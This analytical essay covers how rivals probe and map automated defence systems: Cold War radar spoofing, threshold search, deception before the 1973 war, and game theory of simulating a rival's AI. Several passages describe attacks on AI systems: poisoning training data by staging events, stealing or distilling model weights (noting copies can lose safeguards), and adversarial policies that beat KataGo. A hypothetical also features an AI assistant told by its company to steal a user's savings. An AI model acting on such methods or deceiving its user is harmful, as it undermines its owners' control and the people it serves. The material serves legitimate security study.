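By 1947 the US Air Force was sending bombers fitted with radio receivers around the edges of the Soviet Union. It flew these "ferret" missions because Washington knew so little about Soviet defences, according to Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified article from the National Security Agency's journal. The planes recorded radar signals. When Soviet crews tracked a plane or sent up fighters, American listening stations could also pick up what the crews reported and what controllers told the pilots. The Space Review notes that the radars mattered greatly to Strategic Air Command because its bombers would have had to get past them in a war.

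By Peterson's count, the Soviet Union shot down thirteen American reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 1964. Soviet fighters over the Baltic mistook the first, a navy plane with ten men aboard, for a bomber.

The CIA's Project Palladium tested how faint an object a Soviet radar could detect and how skilled its operators were, which the Americans could not learn by listening alone. Poteat, who helped run the project, describes it in *Engineering in the CIA*. His team captured a radar's signal and sent it back with a changing delay, so that an aircraft that did not exist appeared on the Soviet screen. They could choose its apparent size, speed and path. Listeners then monitored Soviet communications to find out whether the crew was tracking it. The smallest false aircraft that a crew reported indicated the combined ability of the radar and its crew.

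During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the team used equipment on a destroyer to make a false fighter appear on radar, heading towards Havana, while a submarine released metal spheres of different sizes into its path. Cuban fighters took off to intercept it. When one pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the team switched off the false signal. From the measurements, American designers learned how small a stealth aircraft had to look on radar, and later planes met that standard.

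A reaction can also reveal what prompted it. Poteat recalls a large Soviet radar that switched on the instant an American reconnaissance satellite left the ground in California, and switched off during long delays before a launch. The Americans concluded that Soviet spies were reporting on the launches.

States still send aircraft towards each other's defences. Chinese military planes regularly enter Taiwan's air-defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. Such flights can serve several purposes, and outsiders can rarely tell how much they are meant to record the defender's reaction. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) imagines an encounter in such a zone with software on both sides. A Chinese drone harries an American patrol until an unmanned escort calculates that the piloted jet is in danger. The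 escort is too close to shoot, so it rams the drone. Leys expects automation to make such crises more likely but less dangerous, because no pilot dies. He contrasts the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. If he is right, probing will become less risky, since much of the risk in the Cold War was to crews.

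### Six probes to find a line

Suppose a coastal defence system reacts to any aircraft that comes within a fixed distance of the shore, and a rival knows only that this distance is between 0 and 64 km. The rival sends a drone to 32 km from the shore. If the system reacts, the distance is at least 32 km, and if it doesn't, the distance is shorter. Each later drone goes to the midpoint of the remaining range and halves it again, so six probes locate the distance to within 1 km. Each probe has an even chance of setting off a response, so on average three do. Doubling the initial range to 128 km would add only one probe.

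A rival that wants to provoke as few reactions as possible can move inward 1 km at a time and stop at the first reaction. This triggers the system only once, but takes about 32 probes on average and up to 63. If the rival will risk two reactions, it can move in 11 km first, then 10, then 9, and so on. When the system reacts, the rival returns to the last safe distance and moves in 1 km at a time from there. This takes at most 11 probes.

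| Most responses the rival will risk | Most probes it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 |

Probing works only if the same approach always brings the same reaction, which is more often true of software than of people. A fixed rule gives the same output at three in the morning as at noon. If a state has installed one version at forty sites, a result from one site holds at the other thirty-nine, whereas two human crews may behave differently. Software also reacts within seconds, so the rival knows which provocation caused the reaction. A reply that comes six hours later, after calls to the capital, could have other causes.

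People can also be predictable. In autumn 1950, large Chinese forces crossed into Korea mostly unseen, partly because they had learned the patterns of the United Nations' reconnaissance flights.

Real systems are harder to map than one that reacts only to distance. If the reaction also depends on speed and altitude, finding the distance that triggers it for every combination of ten speeds and ten altitudes takes 600 probes, about 300 of which set off a response. A rival can skip some of these probes by guessing that similar approaches bring similar reactions, and its records may also help it build a copy of the system. Owners also change their software, and Leys observes that lessons from an encounter between two systems may not apply to their successors.

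The severity of the response limits probing more than anything else. In the basic deterrence game, the attacker loses 10 points with each retaliation, so a rival that searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range would lose about 30 points to prepare an attack that gains 4. A rival will therefore probe for mild reactions, such as a radar switching on or fighters taking off, and will avoid testing the threshold for a missile strike. The United States learned a great deal about Soviet radars from the ferret flights, but the flights did not directly test when Moscow would use nuclear weapons. Extrapolating from mild reactions to severe ones is risky, as it was for Claude's opponents in Payne's war games.

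### When the line moves

A defender can draw a new trigger distance at random for each approach, so that a rival has no fixed line to find. Suppose the distance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 64 km. A drone at 32 km then sets off a response half the time, and one reaction reveals almost nothing about the next. The rival can learn only the probability of a response at each distance, and learning it takes many probes. If 25 probes at one distance bring 13 responses, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 72%. Even 100 probes leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

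But knowing the odds of a response may be enough for the rival. In the basic game, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation is below 2/7. Under the random rule, the chance of a response at *d* km is 1 − *d*/64, which falls below 2/7 beyond about 46 km. If operating at that distance brought the same payoffs as an attack in the basic game, the rival could treat 46 km as the line. The random rule still leaves a line, but finding it now takes far more probes.

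Choosing the reaction distance at random causes mistakes. The defender's system would react to a harmless aircraft passing at 60 km about once in 16 approaches, and would ignore a raider at 10 km about once in six. Drawing the distance only from between 25 and 35 km would avoid both mistakes, but a rival could then find that band with a few probes by halving the search range each time.

Leys argues that autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable, because an enemy with a more adaptable system could exploit a perfectly predictable one. Some systems may be unpredictable without anyone planning it, as the language models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark were.

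### Hiding, faking and waiting

Defenders can also hide their reactions. During the Vietnam War, American crews known as Wild Weasels hunted North Vietnamese missile batteries by their radar signals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the batteries learned to fire a missile in the general direction of a plane and turn on the tracking radar only at the last moment. They also sent out false launch signals. The CIA's *The Threat of Enemy Neutralization of Radioelectronic Means and Their Protection* (1976), a translated Soviet military article, similarly recommends radio camouflage and the use of different frequencies at one radar post.

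Each of these replies has a drawback for the defender. A missile that flies most of its course without tracking is probably less likely to hit. False signals become less effective with use, because pilots who have seen many fake launch warnings will stop turning back for real ones. A system can also wait a random time before it reacts, so that the rival can't tell which probe it is answering, but it then loses the speed its owner wanted from automation. Delay also weakens the threat, as it did in the pricing example.

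A state that stays silent about a rival's probes may hide its weakness from others, but not from that rival. *The Early Overflights*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Soviet Union never exposed the early American overflights because it would not admit that it could not stop them. The American crews already knew this, and Moscow's silence helped Washington keep the flights secret. The silence wasn't complete, since Peterson records a vigorous Soviet protest in December 1947 over flights above an island in the Bering Strait.

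Secrecy about where the line is does the most harm to deterrence, because a rival has to know where the line is to be deterred by it. If the line is at 40 km and a rival that doesn't want to fight sends an exercise past at 35 km, secrecy has caused the clash. Sacks's blockade has the same problem when the unmanned ships are reliable but the approaching fleet doesn't know it.

### Teaching the defender to stand down

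Probes can change the system that receives them. The best-known human case comes from the period before Egypt's surprise attack on Israel across the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* reports that the Egyptian army held exercises almost every year, and that each one made Israelis fear a real attack. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) compares the effect to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In the spring of 1973 Israel called up reservists at great expense, although its military intelligence rated war very unlikely. When no war came, the intelligence chief's standing rose, and in the autumn senior commanders questioned his estimates less.

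In 1973, Israel's plans counted on about 48 hours' warning of an attack. Egypt announced its autumn manoeuvres well in advance, and units that trained at the canal left some of their men hidden there when they withdrew. On 4 October it announced that it was demobilising 20,000 troops. Israeli leaders received a firm warning about nine and a half hours before the attack, and it gave the wrong time.

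Egypt also knew which signs the Israelis were watching. President Sadat had ordered a study of Israeli thinking about security, which drew on Israeli leaders' press interviews. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. These beliefs worked as a decision rule, and Egypt supplied reassuring inputs, such as press stories about badly maintained equipment and quarrels with Syria. Israeli overconfidence accounts for much of the deception's success, and it is unclear whether Egypt meant to attack in the spring, although Egyptian accounts tend to present all this as one careful design.

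Repeated harmless exercises can mislead even a careful defender. Suppose a warning system initially estimates that one build-up in five leads to an attack, and lowers the estimate to 1/(5 + *n*) after *n* harmless exercises. If being caught unprepared is ten times as bad as mobilising, mobilising is worthwhile only when the estimate is above 10%. The system therefore still recommends mobilising after four harmless exercises, when the estimate is 11%, but recommends standing down after six, when it is 9%. This is a sensible way to learn about storms or equipment faults, but an enemy can stage harmless exercises until the estimate is low and then attack.

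Researchers have found this weakness in formal models of learning defenders. In *Morshed* (2020), a study of spending on computer security, one defender bases its plans on the attacker's last few moves. An attacker who knows this chooses those moves to mislead the defender, then attacks by the route it has used least. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), an attacker misleads a defender about its preferences, and the defender adopts a needlessly cautious plan. This works because the defender always plays the best response to what it has learned.

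The proposed remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy for using what it learns. The policy can be public and may depart slightly from the best response. In the study's example, the learned plan protects each of two targets half the time. Protecting one of them 49% of the time instead removes the attacker's reason for that particular deception.

On 5 October, although intelligence still rated war unlikely, Israel's chief of staff put the armed forces on their highest alert and sent the rest of an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. Those tanks helped to stop Syria from capturing the Golan.

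Some defences can still work after a rival has mapped them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) assumes that the attacker always knows how the defender has spread its resources, while the defender discovers a weak point only after an attack has used it. It proves a limit on how much worse this defender does than one with the best plan drawn up beforehand. The result suits computer networks, which can suffer an attack and recover, but is of little use against a first strike that destroys the means to respond.

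Staged approaches could be more effective against a system that learns from them. If engineers regularly retrain an air-defence system on its own records, hundreds of these approaches will be labelled harmless because the aircraft always turned back. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists poisoning training data among the ways to attack military AI. A rival could do this without breaking into the system, by staging the events that become its data. The same study warns that foreign interference in complex AI systems is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure, so the owners may not notice that a rival is influencing their system's training.

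### Clear lines and the room beneath them

Probing can keep the peace by correcting a dangerous mistake, such as an attacker underestimating the chance of retaliation. Reconnaissance has also calmed fears by correcting mistakes, though it isn't meant to provoke a reaction as probing is. Peterson describes how U-2 photographs of airfields in the late 1950s dispelled the American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range bombers.

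A rival that learns the system's threshold for retaliation also learns how far it can go. If the system ignores anything worth less than 0.2 points to the rival, twenty steps just under that limit gain the rival nearly 4 points, the value of a successful attack, without retaliation. The Atlantic Council's study warns of AI-fuelled hybrid warfare below the threshold of armed conflict and recommends that NATO clarify its escalation thresholds. Clear thresholds would reduce the risk of accidental war but make it easier to operate just beneath them. The study predicts that states will judge an attack by its physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved. Unmanned probes that hurt nobody would therefore tend to stay below the threshold.

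Probing can itself start a conflict. Leys considers a system on the Korean border that would strike automatically once enough North Korean troops had crossed, and whose owners could not call off the strike. He warns that a large military exercise could trigger it by mistake.

A state that knows radar contacts can be faked finds real ones harder to judge. In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats, which appeared only on radar and sonar. Poteat recalls that the White House asked whether someone had deceived the ships' radar as his team had deceived Soviet radars. He asked about the weather, got no answer, and after about an hour accepted the radar operator's word. The next morning's newspapers reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later learned that there had been thunderstorms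 and rough seas that night, and concluded that there had been no torpedo boats.

The case for keeping a fixed threshold secret is weak. A rival can find the threshold in six probes, about three of which lead to a confrontation, while announcing it can warn the rival without any confrontation. Publishing the sensitivity of the radars and the gaps in their coverage, however, would help an attacker without warning anyone. A state could announce the distance at which it will respond and still hide how it detects an approach.

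A rival that learns what triggers a response can operate just short of it. A defender could respond to the total of small encroachments over a month as well as to any single one. The rival would then have to work out how the system adds them up. That rule is harder to discover by probing, but it is also harder to explain in a warning.

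## Could one side build a working copy of the other's system?

A rival with a copy of a defender's software could provoke the copy as often as it liked without the defender knowing. Nobody could do this with the human crews of the Cold War. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easier to duplicate. A developer that has trained one AI system can run millions of instances of it.

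No state is publicly known to have run a copy of another's military decision system. The evidence on whether this is feasible comes mostly from commercial AI models and board games. In principle, a state could steal the model, imitate it from recorded behaviour, reconstruct it by sending it many queries, or start from the same public model as its rival.

### Four ways to get a copy

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the file has an exact copy of the model, including any faults its owners haven't found. The Atlantic Council's study lists espionage and hacking aimed at model weights among the ways to attack military AI, and it rates people as the weakest point because attackers can deceive them. The study draws on interviews and a workshop and describes no actual theft.

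Some weapons may also carry their model into enemy territory. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 paper from China's National University of Defence Technology. Researchers there shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that it could support navigation and targeting without communications. Anyone who recovered such a drone intact might be able to extract the model, or at least test it. But a model that recognises targets would be a small part of any strategic system.

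A state can imitate a rival's system by training a new network to predict what the system did in each recorded situation, but this takes a lot of data. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) cite research that used tens of millions of time steps to imitate software for continuous control, and they expected Go to need more. If a state recorded 500 encounters a year with a rival's system and got 1,000 usable time steps from each, it would need 20 years to collect 10 million, and the rival would have replaced the system long before then. Imitation is much more practical for a simple rule, such as a fixed trigger distance, which a rival can find in six probes.

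A state that can choose its own queries to a rival's system learns faster than one that can only watch the system operate. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) use distillation widely, sometimes with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. For example, researchers in a PLA cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks.

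This is good evidence that a military can transfer a skill from a model it can only query, but weak evidence that the copy would predict the original's decisions. A model that has learned to summarise code as GPT-3.5 does could still give very different advice in a crisis. Anthropic also warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, so a copy might recommend an attack that the original would refuse to. Unlike a commercial chatbot, a fielded military system doesn't answer queries from outsiders.

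The last route needs no access to the rival. Some companies release their models' weights publicly, and militaries have begun to adapt them. TRT World's *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar* carries a 2024 Reuters report on ChatBIT, a tool that six Chinese researchers, some from PLA institutions, built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They adjusted it for intelligence work with 100,000 military dialogue records and hoped to extend it to command decisions. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them on a model that anyone can download. The researchers didn't say whether ChatBIT was in service.

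ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees. It cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, for a command system. Both companies have released model weights, so American analysts could start from the same files if they knew which version the PLA had chosen. They would still lack the military records used to adjust it.

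Two rivals that built on the same public model might both misread the same ambiguous radar track. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk. Each side could look for the other's weaknesses by testing its own software, though it would be hard to tell which weaknesses remained after the other side adjusted its model.

### What a copy was worth in Go

The clearest measurements of how much a copy helps an attacker come from work on Go between 2022 and 2024. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They let themselves run its network on any position but not read its weights, much like a state that has a working copy but can't take it apart.

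Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. When the adversary planned a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. After about 92,000 training games, it learned its first successful strategy, which won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any look-ahead. It won because KataGo passed too early, ending the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

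So the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. It played about 1.01 million games, compared with the 56.6 million KataGo had learned from, and used roughly 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

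The adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo beat strong humans, but the adversary played Go badly and lost to human amateurs, so the results were non-transitive. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave its owners no warning. They typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had already been doing. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different type of network, the transformer. All three resisted the original adversary well. The researchers then trained new adversaries, most starting from earlier ones.

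| Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's wins at 65,536 positions per move | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | Not reported | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker needed more computing than its victim, a transformer program, only because the researchers had trained the victim briefly. All three winning strategies in the table were variations on the ring. Another adversary found a different kind of weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against one fixed attack takes little computing, but that none of their defences stopped an attacker that could train again.

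Later results haven't overturned this. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed two types of network and cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, so the result doesn't show how the program would do against an adversary trained to beat it. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze agents that had learned a two-player game by several methods and trained an opponent against each. Each opponent eventually won more than half its games.

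*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the same weakness in a cooperative game. A program scored 240 when paired with itself, but only 4.6 with a new partner trained to find its weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game. The program had learned to expect its partner to walk around it clockwise.

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An attacker searching a Go program for weaknesses can also see the whole board and has a clear score, so the same search against a military system would be slower and its results less certain.

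### A million games or a handful of probes

Playing 1.01 million games as live provocations, at one a day, would take more than 2,700 years. The rival would also lose nearly all the early encounters, which does no harm in training games but would be disastrous with real forces. Even the 600 live probes needed to map a rule based on distance, speed and altitude would be hard to stage without causing a crisis.

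An attacker who finds a weakness by searching a copy may need very few live encounters to exploit it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program that other people ran on a public server. Human players have since used the attack against several other leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A state could therefore search an open model for weaknesses and try the resulting attack on a closed model it had never queried.

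### What the model's file leaves out

A model is only one part of a deployed system. Its owners also write the instructions it receives, and in Garra's pricing experiment, changing the prompt changed the outcome of many runs. A rival that had stolen the weights but had to guess the instructions could easily mispredict what the system would do. The system also depends on sensors and data links, so a copy tested on clean data might behave differently from the original when a satellite feed is jammed or late.

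People may be the hardest part of the system to copy. In October 1973, a perfect copy of Israel's intelligence assessment would have led Egypt to expect no alert, but the Israeli chief of staff ordered one anyway.

The Go experiments show how much one missing rule can matter. Two versions of KataGo used the same network, but one was patched with an extra rule. They were almost equally strong, with the patched version winning 456 of 1,000 games between them when neither looked ahead. The first adversary beat the unpatched version almost every time and never beat the patched one. The rule also created a weakness, because it sometimes forced KataGo to play a losing move when it should have passed. An adversary that learned to exploit this lost to the version without the rule. A planner who didn't know about the rule could have prepared an attack that would fail and missed one that would have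 worked.

Updates can also make a copy less useful. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the adversary that had won 97% of its games won none of 50 against the new version, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, using about half as much computing as the original attack, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. So an outdated copy can still give an attacker a head start, but only if the attacker can get the updated version to train against.

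### How sure could a planner be?

A planner would test a copy by comparing its predictions with the rival's recorded reactions. At the usual 95% confidence level, a copy that gets 20 out of 20 right could still be wrong up to about 14% of the time. Showing that it is wrong less than 5% of the time takes 59 correct predictions in a row, and showing less than 1% takes 299. These figures assume that the crisis will resemble the recorded encounters, most of which will have been mild.

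Choosing an attack because it works on the copy makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner tries 1,000 different attacks on a copy that is right 95% of the time, and the real system would fail to respond to 10 of them. The copy will show nine or ten of these real gaps but also about 50 false ones, so only about one in six of the gaps the planner finds will be real. The planner could safely test these gaps on the real system only if the attacks were minor.

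An attack that works against a similar system may not work against the real one. Wang and colleagues tested their KataGo adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman Go programs that had learned in much the same way. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human expert's version of the attack did work on Leela Zero, because a person could adapt it to the new opponent. A copy is therefore probably more reliable for finding a broad kind of weakness than for predicting exactly what the fielded system will do next.

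Armed forces are already building software of this general kind. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed PLA procurement requests and found that Chinese officers use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, partly to make up for the PLA's limited combat experience. Officers without that experience have less to check a simulated enemy against, so they may trust the simulation most in the situations where it is least reliable.

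## What happens to deterrence when one side can simulate the other?

A state that trusted its copy of a rival's system could simulate an attack on the copy to see whether it retaliates before deciding whether to attack for real. The evidence on the consequences is mostly mathematical, with a few laboratory experiments on related games. It can show what the incentives would encourage governments to do, but not how strongly governments would respond.

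*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) sets out the basic model. Two players each choose a move, but one of them can first learn, at a cost *c*, exactly what the other will do, and then play its best response. The other player knows about this option but cannot tell whether its rival has used it.

### A fee that makes trust possible

In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company offers her an AI assistant to invest it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told the AI to steal, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects theft, so she declines and nobody gains anything.

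Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always checked, the company would always be honest and checking would waste money, so she sometimes trusts it without checking, and the company sometimes steals. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice checks five times in six and the company steals 7% of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she declines without checking, so simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

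If the price of checking fell to $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six. Her rate of checking doesn't depend on the price, because it has to leave the company indifferent between honesty, which earns it $25,000, and theft, which earns it $150,000 in the one case in six when she doesn't check. The company would change its behaviour instead, stealing 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a change in the cost of simulation alters only the simulated player's strategy, except at a limited number of prices where the equilibrium jumps.

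Simulation can help both sides in a trust game, but in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can help only the simulator. In the two-site game, for example, a defender that guards north or south by coin toss normally holds the attacker to an average of zero. An attacker that can see the result of the toss strikes the unguarded site every time and gains 1 point, minus the points deducted for simulating.

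Simulation can also harm both players. In another example, two partners could start a business worth 100 to each, and the first would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The second wouldn't try to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison. If the second could simulate the first's choice of password, theft would be easy, so the first would refuse to start the business. Rival states could likewise lose cooperation that relies on secret codes or unannounced inspections.

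### What an attacker gains by seeing the draw

In the basic deterrence game, an attacker that cannot simulate holds back once the probability of retaliation, *r*, reaches 2/7. An attacker that can see the defender's draw strikes only when the defender would yield. It gains 4 points in those cases and nothing in the others, so simulating is worth

4 × (1 − *r*) − *c*.

This is above zero unless *r* is at least 1 − *c*/4. To deter both a blind attack and a simulated one, the defender needs *r* to be at least the larger of 1 − *c*/4 and 2/7.

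| Cost of simulating (*c*) | Probability of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| About 2.9 or more | 29% |

A defender that retaliates half the time deters an attacker that can't simulate it, because attacking would lose the attacker 3 points on average. If the attacker can simulate the defender for 1 point, it gains 1 point on average by simulating first and attacking only when the defender won't retaliate. The defender then loses 2 points on average and never retaliates.

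The attacker's loss of 10 points from retaliation doesn't appear in the new formula. Doubling that loss makes a blind attacker easier to deter, but the threshold for an attacker that loses 1 point by simulating stays at 75%. Denial still works, because defences that cut the attacker's gain from 4 to 2 lower the threshold to 50%. A state that feared simulation would therefore benefit more from better defences than from a bigger arsenal, at least in this simple game.

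So far, *c* has covered a single simulation of one attack. With software, getting the copy probably takes most of the effort, and further runs take little. Suppose the attacker gives up 1 point once and can then try ten different attacks on the copy, each with an independent 75% chance of retaliation. The chance that at least one would go unanswered is 94%, so the copy is worth about 2.8 points after subtracting the point given up. To deter this attacker, the defender would have to retaliate against each attack at least 97% of the time. Real responses to ten similar attacks wouldn't be independent, so the required rate would be somewhere between 75% and 97%.

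### Showing the odds but hiding the draw

An attacker can foresee a defender's random choice only if it can predict the source of the randomness. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study the case where it can't. They imagine a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using a random number generator. An opponent that can predict the generator wins every game, but knowing only that the robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help.

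Most software generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a stored number, called the seed, so a copy with the same seed makes the same draws. If the defender's system instead uses a hardware device that measures physical noise, there is no seed to copy, and the attacker can learn *r* but not the draw. The original threshold of 2/7 then deters again, even if simulation is free. After 1,000 runs of a copy, the attacker would know *r* to within about 3 percentage points, so a careful defender might set *r* at 33% instead of 29%.

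Letting a random draw decide whether to retaliate lowers the probability of retaliation needed for deterrence from certainty to about 30%, but it depends on two things that outsiders may find hard to check. The defender must still bind its system to follow the draw, and the attacker must believe the odds. A stolen file could show that the system consults a hardware device without revealing the device's odds, and a device set never to retaliate would look the same in the file.

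Physical randomness also protects the partners with the password. If the password is generated randomly, the simulator learns only that every password is equally likely, and the business can go ahead.

But hiding the draw can destroy trust. In Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 version of the trust game, Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob, whose robot will act for him. Cooperation earns each of them 20, while theft costs Alice 100 and earns Bob 100. If Alice has already looked at the odds, she will lend as long as the robot cooperates at least 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore lowers its cooperation to that level, which cuts Alice's expected profit to zero. Because she can't recover the cost of looking, she stops looking and the deal collapses.

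They prove that learning only the odds never creates an equilibrium better for both players when the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own. A defender is in this position because it responds after the attack. If keeping *r* high is a burden, the defender will lower it to about 2/7, just as Bob reduces his robot's cooperation. Deterrence still holds at that level, but it fails if the attacker underestimates *r* even slightly.

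Partial trust can let both players in the lending game profit, if simulation is cheap enough. Suppose Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms, and the robot can't tell which terms she has chosen. Bob then has to stop trimming at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to the safer terms. The equivalent for rival armies would be a partial withdrawal that the other side's software couldn't distinguish from a full one, but satellites would usually reveal the difference.

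### Copies that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the attacker's copy is right with probability *a*, whether the defender is going to yield or retaliate, and the attacker strikes whenever the copy predicts yielding. Against a defender that retaliates half the time, this policy is worth

4 × 0.5*a* − 10 × 0.5 × (1 − *a*) = 7*a* − 5.

The attacker breaks even when the copy is right about 71% of the time. If the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time, the copy has to be right 88% of the time. The required accuracy rises with the retaliation rate, *r*, because the attacker has fewer chances to strike without retaliation and the copy's mistakes lead to retaliation more often.

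An earlier calculation gave the accuracy a planner could safely assume after testing a copy of its rival against the rival's recorded reactions. The table converts those figures into the probability of retaliation that would deter the planner if simulation were free.

| Correct predictions in a row | Accuracy the planner can assume | Retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 71% |
| 59 | 95% | 88% |
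| 299 | 99% | 98% |

The severity of retaliation also matters again when the copy makes errors. If the attacker's loss doubles to 20 points, the accuracy it needs from the copy against a defender that retaliates half the time rises from 71% to 83%.

In the surprise-attack game, where each side strikes if it thinks the other probably will, a more accurate copy of the rival can increase the temptation to strike first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is about to strike. If a copy that is right 90% of the time predicts a strike, the true chance is 50%. Striking first is the better choice only above 57%, so the side with the copy waits. If the copy is right 95% of the time, the chance is 68%, and that side strikes. It would strike in 14% of such crises, and in about a third of those the rival would have waited.

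That calculation treats the 10% as fixed, but a rival that knows about the copy might behave differently. If the simulator always matches what it foresees, a rival that plans to strike gets −7 and a rival that plans to wait gets 0, so it waits. Kovařík and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that simulation removes the bad equilibrium from the stag hunt if simulating slightly raises the simulator's payoff instead of lowering it. The corresponding equilibrium in the surprise-attack game is the one where both sides strike.

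In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) analyse the closest existing model of a strike based on imperfect information. In their model, a weak country decides whether to build a nuclear bomb, and a strong country then uses intelligence to decide whether to destroy the weak country's facilities. Both sides know how accurate the intelligence is. The weak country can open its facilities to prove that it has no bomb, but some governments would find this so damaging that they would rather be attacked.

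In this model, poor intelligence makes the strong country more aggressive, and very accurate intelligence makes it more cautious, even after a report that there is a bomb. The weak country has less reason to build a bomb that the strong country would probably detect, so an alarming report is more likely to be a mistake. But the strong country may still attack because the weak one refuses inspection, even when the weak country hasn't built a bomb and the intelligence correctly reports that.

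*Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023) extended the model. More accurate intelligence benefits both countries if both know how accurate it is, but it doesn't necessarily help the weak country if only the strong one knows. In that second case, a higher estimate of the accuracy by the weak country makes both sides less aggressive.

A state with a good copy of its rival's decision system might therefore reduce the risk of war by letting the rival know how good the copy is. In these models, however, the intelligence concerns whether a weapon exists, which changes slowly, whereas a copy has to predict what a system will do in the next hour. The strong country in the models also faces no retaliation, only the risk of a wasted attack on a country without a bomb. The results therefore apply better to a powerful state facing a much weaker one than to two nuclear rivals.

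### A threat that the rival can check

If an attacker can simulate a defender's software and see that it would yield, the defender can no longer bluff. Simulation can also make a real threat believable without a war, a test or a show of force.

Suppose an attacker always simulates the defender before it decides. The defender loses 4 points if its software yields, but nothing if its software always retaliates, because the attacker sees the retaliation in the simulation and holds back. The defender therefore has good reason to install the retaliation rule, although certain retaliation has drawbacks of its own. The attacker then gets 0, whereas without simulation it would have attacked and gained 4. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game with the same structure, in which simulation hurts the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. An attacker in this position would benefit from convincing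 its rival that it never simulates.

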